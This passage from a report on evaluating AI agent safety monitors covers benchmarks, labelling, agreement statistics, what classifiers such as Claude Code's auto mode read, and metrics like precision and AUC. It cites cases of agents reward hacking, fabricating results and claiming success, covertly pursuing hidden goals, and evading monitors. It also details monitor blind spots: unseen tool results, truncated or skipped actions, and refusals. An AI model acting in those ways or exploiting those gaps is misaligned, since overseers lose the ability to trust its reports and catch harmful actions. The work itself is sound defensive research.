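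Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built *HINTBench* from safe transcripts that a model had written. They chose one to three points in each transcript and had the model insert a fault at each point. In one transcript, the agent looks up the addresses of several Miami hotels. One lookup fails, but the agent invents the missing address and announces that it has found them all. The collection contains 400 synthetic risky transcripts and 136 synthetic safe ones.

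Researchers who insert a fault into a run know exactly which step is unsafe, so they can test whether a monitor identifies it. But the fault may stand out from the rest of the run. If an agent is careful for twenty steps and then makes a crude mistake, a monitor may respond more to the drop in quality than to the harm. The proportion of unsafe runs is also unrealistically high. A monitor that flagged all 536 synthetic transcripts would be correct for 75% of them.

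Wang and colleagues added 30 risky and 30 safe transcripts based on real cases from audits of office agents. They removed or rewrote confidential details and released no original logs, so the transcripts are reconstructions that show realistic failures in rewritten text. Thirty risky cases also allow only a rough estimate of a monitor's detection rate. If a monitor caught 27 of them, its true rate on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

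How researchers produce the unsafe runs can determine whether a monitor looks reliable. According to *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the method used. In the full paper, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), Griffin, Makins and colleagues warn that constructed transcripts can contain visible traces of their construction, which affect the monitor's judgement. Using a miss rate as evidence about real use therefore requires explaining why the constructed runs are informative, which Griffin and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

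Researchers can test for some of these traces by replacing the harmful step in an unsafe transcript with a harmless one and having the monitor score the edited copy. For the tidying agent, they would replace the command that deletes the colleague's two unfinished branches. If the score hardly falls, the monitor was probably reacting to something other than the harmful step.

### Checks, people and models as labellers

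Runs from all of these sources need labels. If the harm leaves a trace in the environment, a program can label the run by checking for it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair faulty business software. After each repair, a program restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. It also checked that protected data was intact and that the agent had changed only what the task allowed. The paper reports 448 runs in which the agent changed a setting that was off limits.

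Such checks take few resources to run and give the same answer every time, but they detect only the kinds of damage somebody anticipated. They can also miss failed attempts. If the tidying agent tries to delete a colleague's branch and the server rejects the command, the branches don't change, but a monitor should still have flagged the command. Researchers therefore need one label for what the agent tried to do and another for what happened.

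Some checks also need a cut-off, such as how much worse a run must do on the hidden test than on the public one before it counts as reward hacking. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks, about 70% of the runs that were not reward hacking still did at least slightly worse on the hidden test, so a rule that counted every drop would have mislabelled most of them.

People can take context into account, but they are slow and often disagree. For *HINTBench*, Wang and colleagues had three annotators decide whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate transcripts. The annotators were unanimous on 71%, and the benchmark uses only transcripts that all three accepted. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the borderline cases that a monitor will encounter in practice.

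For *ATBench*, people checked all 1,000 transcripts after models had written and filtered them. They changed only five of the "safe" or "unsafe" labels but made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels for cause, mistake and harm. This suggests that it is much easier to judge whether a transcript is unsafe than why. However, the reviewers were correcting existing labels and might have disagreed more often if they had labelled the transcripts from scratch.

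Language models can label thousands of runs, as in Zhang's study, but they need a precise definition of the behaviour. In Prasad and colleagues' coin-flip task, agents often read the answers in the public test file and used them to choose between programs, although their instructions forbade this. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking unless it affected the submitted program. A monitor that correctly flagged the forbidden step would therefore have raised a false alarm, according to the label, whenever the step didn't affect the submission.

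Labellers also need enough evidence. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used two language models to review runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Without screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. Labellers should therefore see the full record of a run, even if the monitor sees only part of it.

Different ways of judging the same runs can give very different results. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared the built-in scoring of tau2-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, with a language model's verdicts. The two agreed on only 56% of 2,160 runs. They were judging task success, but a team that labels safety must also choose between a fixed rule and a model's judgement.

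### Agreement beyond chance

Labellers make mistakes, so researchers often have two of them label the same runs and measure how often they agree. The raw agreement rate is misleading when unsafe runs are rare, because two labellers who mark nearly every run safe will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let A be the share of runs on which two labellers agree, and C the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

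kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 runs of the branch task:

| | Second person: unsafe | Second person: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First person: unsafe | 1 | 4 |
| First person: safe | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 runs, so A is 0.92. Each labels 5% of runs unsafe and 95% safe. By chance, they would both say "unsafe" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases and both say "safe" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so C is 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. This low figure reflects a real problem, since the two people agree on only one of the nine runs that either of them labeled unsafe.

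Almost the same raw agreement can come with a much higher kappa. In *ARE-bench* (2026), two language models marked 9,874 checklist items about agents' research work as pass or fail. They agreed on 92.76% of items, with a kappa of 0.717. Failures were more common than unsafe runs in the example above, and the models agreed on 1,116 of them. But kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreement. In 648 of the 715 items they disagreed on, the DeepSeek model failed the item and the Qwen model passed it. Publishing the four counts, as *ARE-bench* does, lets readers see this.

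Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Researchers calculate the expected disagreement by pooling everybody's labels. In the branch example, the two people disagree on 8% of runs. Two labels picked at random from all 200 would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.095, again about 0.16. Cohen's kappa requires the same two labellers for every run, but alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. Alpha can also handle ordered scales, where confusing "harmless" with "severe" should count for more than confusing "serious" with "severe". If every run has three or more labels and none are missing, researchers can also use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa. The *HINTBench* annotators reached 0.54 on this measure, although pairs of them agreed on 81% of transcripts on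 average.

Many papers report none of these statistics. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban selected the papers to cover particular topics and known problems, so the share across the field may differ. For safety scoring, Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70, or at least 0.80 when scores are used to decide whether a company may deploy a system.

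High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because labellers can share a mistake. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had six language models judge agents' tool calls. On average, pairs of models agreed 79.1% of the time when they could see the correct answer and 92.6% of the time when they couldn't. Average kappa also rose, from 0.419 to 0.559. The paper attributes the increase to a prompt that pushed the models towards the same verdicts.

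Comparing model labels with human labels can reveal mistakes that the models share. In Prasad and colleagues' study, the two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. The researchers also had people label 31 runs, most of them difficult. Among the runs with clear verdicts, the two models agreed on 23, and the human label contradicted them on five of those. Because most of the 31 runs were difficult, these disagreements reveal little about how accurate the models are on ordinary runs.

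### Four judges of the same runs

Model judges can also disagree so much that the choice of judge determines the result. Fu and colleagues had four language models look for reward hacking in the 3,000 runs of *Incident-Arena*. Each judge gave a run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 or more counted as a flag. For each judge, the table gives the share of runs it flagged among the 2,272 that all four scored, and the number of runs it refused to judge.

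| Judge | Share flagged | Refused, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 11 |

Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.121 to 0.670. Suppose a monitor flagged exactly the same runs as Claude Opus 5.5. Its detection rate would be 100% when measured against that judge's labels, but at most 30% against GPT-6 Astra's, because GPT-6 Astra flagged far more runs.

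Much of this disagreement is about how suspicious a run must look to be flagged. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.204, but when Fu and colleagues ranked the runs by each judge's suspicion score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.854, so the judges largely agreed on which runs looked more suspicious than others. The flagged conduct also varied widely and included searches for solution files that didn't affect the outcome. Rates of more serious exploits, which required a score of 0.85, were between 0% and 3.2%.

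Using the same cut-off for every judge is therefore a mistake. Researchers can instead have people label some of the runs, then choose the cut-off for each judge that best matches those labels. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether 15% or 68% is closer to the truth, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that any judge is more accurate than the others.

The refusals may also distort the comparison. For 728 runs, at least one judge gave no score, nearly always because it refused. If models are more likely to refuse to score runs that look like hacking, the scored runs will include too few cases of hacking. Researchers should count the unscored runs as unlabelled, never as safe, and have a person or another model label them.

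### When small errors fill the unsafe set

Even a very accurate labeller can produce a poor set of unsafe runs when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are unsafe, a base rate of 1%. The labeller correctly marks all 100, but also wrongly marks 1% of the 9,900 safe runs as unsafe. The "unsafe" set then has 199 runs, and about half of them (99) are safe.

A perfect monitor would flag the 100 runs that are really unsafe and ignore the other 99. Measured against these labels, its detection rate would be only 50%. A worse monitor that repeated all the labeller's mistakes would score 100%, which could happen if developers had trained it on the labeller's output.

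Errors of this size could matter in Zhang's study. If the labelling model wrongly reported severe monitor evasion in 1% of the SWE-chat sessions, those errors would account for about 50 of the roughly 95 cases. Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases when developing the rubric. The same error rate does little harm in a balanced collection of 500 safe and 500 unsafe transcripts, because it puts only five safe transcripts in the unsafe set.

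Missing an unsafe run causes the opposite problem. If the labeller misses 20 of the 100 unsafe runs, a perfect monitor will still flag them, and the researchers will count those 20 correct flags as false alarms. This hardly changes the false positive rate, because there are so many safe runs, but it makes a fifth of the monitor's flags look wrong.

Checking all 10,000 labels by hand would be expensive, but checking the 199 runs in the unsafe set is feasible and would remove the 99 mistakes. To find unsafe runs that were labelled safe, researchers also need to read a random sample of the runs labelled safe. Rereading only the runs on which the monitor and the label disagree would save time, but each correction would turn an apparent error by the monitor into a success, while mistakes that the monitor and the labeller share would stay in the data.

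## What does the monitor read, and how does it score a run?

A monitor reads part of a transcript and returns a score. Researchers decide which part it reads, what form the score takes and what to record if the monitor returns no score. These decisions can change the detection rate (the share of unsafe cases the monitor flags) and the false positive rate (the share of safe cases it flags).

### Rules, judges and probes

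The simplest monitor is a pattern rule, like the crude one that flags every deletion in the branch task. It uses almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same input.

A language-model judge receives written instructions and some of the transcript, and returns a verdict or a score. It can assess an action against the user's request, but it is slower and more expensive than a rule, and it may return different results for the same input.

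The third kind of monitor, a probe, reads the agent's activations, which are the large sets of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. *GateWatch* (2026) describes probes as classifiers trained on these numbers. The agent's model already computes them, so a probe can use much less compute than a second language model. But researchers need access to the model's internals, and an ordinary probe gives no readable reason for its score.

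A probe can also score an action before the agent takes it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe read an agent's activations just after a tool had returned text with planted instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out.

### One action, from transcript to flag

Suppose the tidying agent has listed the branches on the server and now proposes a single command that deletes all thirty. The harness holds the command back and prepares a prompt for a judge. From the transcript, it copies the user's request, the company's rule about merged branches, the earlier listing and the proposed command. The prompt ends with an instruction to explain the judgement briefly and then give a whole number from 1 (clearly safe) to 10 (clearly unsafe).

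The judge compares the command with the listing, finds two unmerged branches and returns a 9. A small program extracts the number from the reply. The threshold is 7, so the harness records a flag, along with the score, the full prompt and reply, and the exact version of the judge.

If the harness had left out the listing, the judge would have seen only a request to clean up and a command that deletes thirty branches. It might have returned a 4 because the user asked for a cleanup, or an 8 because the deletion is irreversible, but neither score would have taken the colleague's unfinished work into account.

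The form of a monitor's answer also affects how well it separates unsafe runs from safe ones. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built monitors to detect agents that covertly pursue harmful goals. They measured this separation at false positive rates of up to 20%, on a scale where a perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.1. A single yes-or-no answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.269, and the average of five such answers got 0.495. A single score from 1 to 10 got 0.905.

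Part of this gap comes from the measure itself. A yes-or-no monitor has only one false positive rate, and if that rate is above 20%, the monitor scores poorly however many unsafe runs it catches. But a "yes" also loses information, because it doesn't distinguish a borderline case from an obvious one.

Some providers reveal the probability of each token the judge could have written, and researchers can use these probabilities to recover a finer score. Let Y be the total probability of the tokens that mean "yes" and N the total for "no". The score is then

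Y / (Y + N).

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of models that check reasoning, uses this score rather than the written verdict as its baseline. Two actions that both get a "yes" might score 0.55 and 0.99, and a team with time to review only one would want to know which one scored higher.

### One action, a few steps or the whole run

A monitor that scores each action can stop a harmful one before it runs. Scoring the whole run takes into account how the steps fit together, but by then the damage may be done. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to somebody outside the company. Each step may look harmless, but together they leak data.

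The study ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and set aside 72 runs (38 unsafe and 34 safe) for testing monitors. The table shows how often three simple monitors flagged these runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The judge was Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% (30–60%) | 55.9% (39–71%) |
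| Judge, one step at a time | 52.6% (37–68%) | 38.2% (24–55%) |
| Judge, with three recent steps | 57.9% (42–72%) | 47.1% (31–63%) |

The keyword rules flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. With three steps of context, the judge caught two more unsafe runs but also wrongly flagged three more safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that context made the judge more likely to flag runs without helping it distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference.

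The figure for the keyword rules is low partly because of how detection was defined. The rules flagged steps that used a network tool, and only runs with network access could count as violations, so the rules presumably flagged nearly every unsafe run at some point. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the flag often came too late. Apparently, a flag on the violating step itself earned no credit, although a monitor that checks actions before they run could still have blocked that step.

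The paper's own monitor did far better, flagging 94.7% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then looks up how often earlier runs of the same type of task led to a violation after reaching the same point.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor and the labels both depend on the same rules for assigning risk levels, and the type of task nearly determines the label. Of the 357 runs, all 100 communication runs were unsafe, as were 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would catch 97% of the unsafe runs and flag 12% of the safe ones.

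The labels may also penalize judges for correct decisions. The labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an agent that removed all private details before sending an email could still be labeled unsafe. A judge's correct decision to let that email through would then count as a miss.

When a monitor scores single actions, researchers need a way to turn those scores into a verdict on the run. The usual way is to flag the run if any action gets a flag, and this makes false positives accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags a share *p* of safe actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a safe run of *n* actions is

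1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe actions would wrongly flag 22.6% of safe runs with five actions, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty, if its errors were independent. Errors within a run are often correlated, which lowers these rates. Without assuming independence, the rate for ten actions could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A paper that reports a "5% false positive rate" therefore needs to specify whether it means 5% of actions or 5% of runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs averaged about eight steps. A judge that wrongly flagged 6% of steps would flag about 39% of safe runs of that length, close to the 38.2% they measured.

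Showing the monitor more of the preceding steps can help a little. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge's detection rate was 58% when it read only the current step, 60% when it also read three preceding steps, 62% with five and 60% with all of them. The time per check rose from 510 to 850 milliseconds. *StepShield* attributes the drop from 62% to 60% to irrelevant early steps, but a two-point difference is weak evidence for this.

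Long transcripts can affect particular monitors much more than the average monitor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on transcripts of between 2 and 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts barely beat chance on long ones, and their short-transcript results did not predict the drop. Researchers should therefore test a monitor on runs as long as those it will read in use.

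### When the evidence is missing from the input

A monitor can appear to detect a fault that is absent from the text it reads. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted one fault into each of a set of correct runs from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault.

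For these faults, the judge's input was the same as for the correct run, so its apparent detection rate was the rate at which it flagged correct runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the original runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero here. When the same model was told to check every step, it flagged all of the faulty runs of these types and none of 100 correct ones.

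The user's request can be as important to a monitor as the agent's steps. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses. The client's request sets out which systems the agent may touch, so the same command can be allowed on one machine and forbidden on another. Professional testers labelled 4,897 tool calls and judged that 7.7% went beyond the permitted scope.

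Caldwell and colleagues gave eight judge models five versions of the input. The smallest contained only a general policy and the proposed call. The other four added, in turn, the user's request, the earlier tool calls, summaries of the tools' results, and the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning. Without the user's request, the judges detected almost no violations. In the branch task, a judge with only a general policy could not determine whether the user wanted the branches deleted.

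### What auto mode reads

Monitors do not always work better with more text, and Claude Code's auto mode deliberately withholds much of it from its classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the November 2026 version also reads the project's file of standing instructions and skips read-only calls such as file searches.

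Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could mislead the classifier, for example with a claim that the user implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs these results to judge an action. For example, sending a project's secrets to an outside address goes against the user's wishes, whatever led the agent to do it.

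Anthropic also tried adding the prose and the tool results back, but the classifier did worse on its test set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's account of its actions influence the verdict. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

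This is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle how much a monitor should read. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and the test set had only 52 actions, so one changed verdict moves the miss rate by about two percentage points. Both kinds of text were also added at once, so we can't tell which of them did the harm.

Storf and colleagues gave their agents a secret task. They found that reading an agent's reasoning helped their monitors when the agent revealed the task there and not in its tool calls. An overeager agent, by contrast, has no secret to reveal. They still left the reasoning out of their main tests, because future agents may not produce reasoning that people can read or trust.

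A drawback of auto mode's design is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent issues a command to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have found that name in a list or made it up, but the classifier receives the same command either way.

The branch task has the same problem. The listing that shows which branches are unmerged is a tool result, so the classifier receives the branch names but not their status. It might block a command that deletes only the twenty-eight merged branches as readily as one that deletes all thirty. Blocking the first command would be a false positive that a judge with the listing could avoid.

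Anthropic has since given some facts back to the classifier. Claude Code itself now checks the project's state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also gets information about whether a project is public. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This approach supplies checked facts without raw text that could contain hostile instructions. It doesn't solve the branch task, because the check only covers changes that haven't been saved to the project's history, and an unmerged branch can contain work already saved there.

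The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to block when in doubt, and it outputs a single token, yes to block the action or no to let it run. If the output is yes, the model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Most actions need only the first stage. The second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

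The second stage, which does the reasoning, receives only the actions that the first stage flags, so the two together can never catch more than the first alone. Researchers need to run the stages in sequence, because testing the second stage on every action might credit it with catching actions it would never receive in use.

### Scores that hide a failure

Some monitoring faults produce no error message and leave the results table looking normal. A common one is truncation, or cutting a long text to fit the monitor's input. For example, the programming agent Qwen Code shortens long edits and instructions to sub-agents before its classifier reads them, according to its documentation, *Auto Mode*.

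If truncation removes the unsafe step from a run, the monitor will flag that run about as often as it flags a safe one. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe runs when it reads them in full. If truncation removes the unsafe step from a fifth of the unsafe runs, the detection rate falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5%, or 73%.

Lost text can also raise the false positive rate if it contained the user's permission for an action, or cause the monitor to miss a violation if it contained a prohibition. Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose a limit such as "don't push" when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, because the classifier rereads the transcript for such limits each time it checks an action.

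Excluding long runs avoids truncation, but the result then covers only the shorter runs. In a side experiment with an open model, Storf and colleagues had to drop runs longer than 24,000 tokens, which left about 6,700 of 7,500. If long runs are harder to judge, the detection rate for the remaining runs will be higher than the rate for all runs.

*StopLoss* (2026), a study of monitors that predict when an agent will fail, shortens long inputs more openly. It cuts each action to 700 characters and each result to 900. If the whole input is still too long, it removes text from the middle and marks the gap. Its software rejects any input that still exceeds the limit. Every monitor gets the same shortened text, so none has an advantage, but they can all miss the same step.

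Some actions never reach the monitor. Auto mode allows most read-only actions and most file edits inside the project without running the classifier. A user's permission rules can also approve a command before it reaches the classifier, and Anthropic acknowledges that even a narrow rule may let a destructive command through.

Suppose agents take 50 unsafe actions, and the classifier reads 40 of them and flags 36. The detection rate calculated from the classifier's log is 90%, but the whole system caught only 72% of the unsafe actions. Skipped actions also affect the false positive rate. If the classifier reads 40 of 100 safe actions and flags four, the rate is 10% of the safe actions it read, or 4% of all safe actions. Researchers can report both figures if the transcript records which actions the monitor reviewed.

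A monitor may also fail to return a usable score because its reply has the wrong format or it refuses to judge the material. Storf and colleagues gave such runs a 5 on their scale of 1 to 10. The effect of this seemingly neutral score depends entirely on the threshold.

Suppose a monitor refuses to score 10 of 100 unsafe runs and flags 81 of the other 90. Suppose also that it never returns a 5 or 6, so thresholds of 5 and 7 treat its real scores alike. At a threshold of 7, the ten refusals count as misses and the detection rate is 81%. At a threshold of 5, they count as detections and the rate is 91%. Leaving out the refusals gives a detection rate of 90%, but hides the monitor's failure to judge a tenth of the unsafe runs. Among safe runs, giving refusals a default score instead of leaving them out would raise the false positive rate at the lower threshold and slightly reduce it at the higher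 one.

Like model labellers, monitors may well refuse more often on unsafe runs. Researchers should therefore record "no score" as a separate result, report how often it occurred in safe and unsafe runs, and then handle those runs by whatever rule the real system would follow.

In auto mode, an action generally doesn't run automatically if the classifier gives no verdict. Counting these blocks as flags would inflate both the detection rate and the false positive rate. According to Anthropic, Claude Code versions before 2.1.225 showed the same message for a block the classifier had decided on and a block that occurred because a separate safety system had refused the classifier's request, so transcripts from those versions may mix the two. The app's list of recently denied actions, by contrast, leaves out blocks that came from a refusal or an unreadable reply.

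Even readable scores can be less informative than the scale allows. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) asked language models to rate solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Some models used most of the scale, but others gave nearly everything a score close to 10. A scale of 1 to 100 may not help much, because models tend to choose multiples of five, according to Storf and colleagues.

When many runs share a score, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many runs are flagged. Suppose 3 of 100 safe runs score 8 or more, and another 12 score exactly 7. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 raises the false positive rate from 3% to 15%, and no threshold in between gives 5%. If a paper reports detection "at a 5% false positive rate" for this monitor, readers need to know how it handled the ties. A histogram of the scores shows these ties clearly.

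The wording of the prompt can make the monitor's job too easy. When Storf and colleagues checked whether their synthetic transcripts contained the intended harm, they told the checking model what the agent had been instructed to do, but they withheld this information from the monitors they were testing. They point out that confirming a known plan is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

If details of the specific attack slip into the monitor's prompt, the detection rate will probably rise, and the false positive rate may fall because the monitor can ignore other odd behavior. In the branch task, it is fair to give the monitor the company's rule, which would be available in real use, but not to warn it that this agent may try to delete two particular branches. Researchers can test for this problem by rescoring the same transcripts with a general prompt.

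Finally, the monitor may change. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and its default is now Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable, Claude Code can substitute another, so two people with the same settings may have different monitors. An update can raise or lower either error rate.

Published comparisons can go out of date in the same way. A test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 compared auto mode with the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. By the time Anthropic published the results in August, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results. Researchers who control the monitor can use the same version throughout an experiment. If they don't control it, they can score a small set of stored transcripts several times at the start of the experiment and again at the end, then check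 whether the scores have shifted by more than they normally vary between repeated scorings.

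## How is detection measured?

Each run falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the monitor flagged it and whether its label is safe or unsafe. Suppose a company's tidying agents make 10,000 runs, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor flags 90 of the unsafe runs and 495 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
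| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

These counts give four rates.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Miss rate | Share of unsafe runs that it does not flag | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of safe runs that it flags | 495 / 9,900 | 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that point to unsafe runs | 90 / 585 | 15% |

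This monitor catches most unsafe runs and wrongly flags few safe ones, yet 85% of its flags are false. As with labelling errors, this happens because safe runs greatly outnumber unsafe ones.

A test set in which half the runs are unsafe hides this problem. With 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe runs, the same monitor would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

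precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Researchers can use this formula to adjust a result from a balanced test set for the base rate they expect in practice, as long as the test runs resemble real ones. For example, at a base rate of 2%, about the rate at which Zhang found severe overselling in coding sessions, the monitor's precision would be 27%.

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged runs. If people review them, they read 585 runs instead of 10,000, and about 15% of those are unsafe. If the monitor blocks every run it flags, it disrupts 495 safe runs to stop 90 unsafe ones.

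Papers often combine these rates into one number. F1 combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The monitor in the example has an F1 of 0.92 on the balanced test set and 0.26 on the 10,000 runs, so F1 scores can't be compared across test sets with different base rates. Accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor classifies correctly, is even less helpful when unsafe runs are rare. The monitor's accuracy on the 10,000 runs is 95%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would get 99%.

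Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, doesn't change with the base rate. It is 0.85 for this monitor on both sets, and 0 for a monitor that flags everything or nothing. But J weights a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false positives equally. Among the 10,000 runs, a percentage point of misses is one run, while a percentage point of false positives is 99 runs.

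### False alarms from existing monitors

Several published monitors produce many false alarms even on test sets with plenty of unsafe runs. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, checked 510 flags from four combinations of monitor and test set and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false. They also checked 4,054 flags on a larger test set, Agent-SafetyBench.

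| Test set | Monitor | Flags | False flags | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 2B | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG 4B | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard 4B | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG 4B | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |

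The last column is one minus precision, which is the share of flagged runs that were safe. Yan and colleagues call the shares on the first two test sets a "high false-positive rate", but a false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that the monitors flagged. The column doesn't show that because it leaves out the safe runs that the monitors passed.

In the two AgentDoG 4B rows, the same monitor has a false share of 45.4% on one test set and 8.8% on Agent-SafetyBench. Agent-SafetyBench may contain more unsafe runs, or the monitor may handle its safe runs better, and we can't tell which from the flags alone. In real use, where unsafe runs are much rarer, the share of false flags would probably be higher than any figure in the table.

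The ATBench results are poor even for a balanced test set. About half of ATBench's transcripts are unsafe, so if the held-out part has the same balance, a monitor that flagged runs at random would be wrong in about half of its flags. Both monitors did slightly worse, although with only 132 flags between them this could be chance.

Raising the threshold helps only if false flags tend to have lower risk scores than correct ones. Yan and colleagues tested this by sorting each monitor's flags by the risk scores that monitor gave them. Of the 104 flags with the lowest scores, 50 were false, compared with about 49 expected in a random selection. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed correct flags almost as fast as false ones.

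They then trained a separate model to rank the flags, using 40 runs known to be safe for each combination and no safety labels for the flags themselves. Of the 104 flags it ranked most likely to be false, on average 65 were false and 39 were genuine. The ranking helps reviewers who want to clear false alarms first, but they still need to read each flag before dismissing it.

### Choosing a threshold

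When a monitor's scores help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones, the threshold determines how many of each it flags. Suppose three unsafe runs score 9, 7 and 4, and four safe runs score 8, 3, 2 and 1.

| Threshold | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
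| 1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 12 possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe run, and the unsafe run scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

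The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones few companies would use, such as those that flag half of all safe runs. Two monitors with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly in practice. For example, two monitors could both have an AUC of 0.9 even though monitor A gives 80% of unsafe runs a higher score than any safe run but can't distinguish the other 20% from safe runs at all, while monitor B's scores for unsafe runs have the same distribution as its scores for the highest-scoring fifth of safe runs.

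| False positive rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

A is the better choice for a company that can tolerate few false positives, and B is better for one that can review a fifth of its safe runs. Researchers can show this difference by reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

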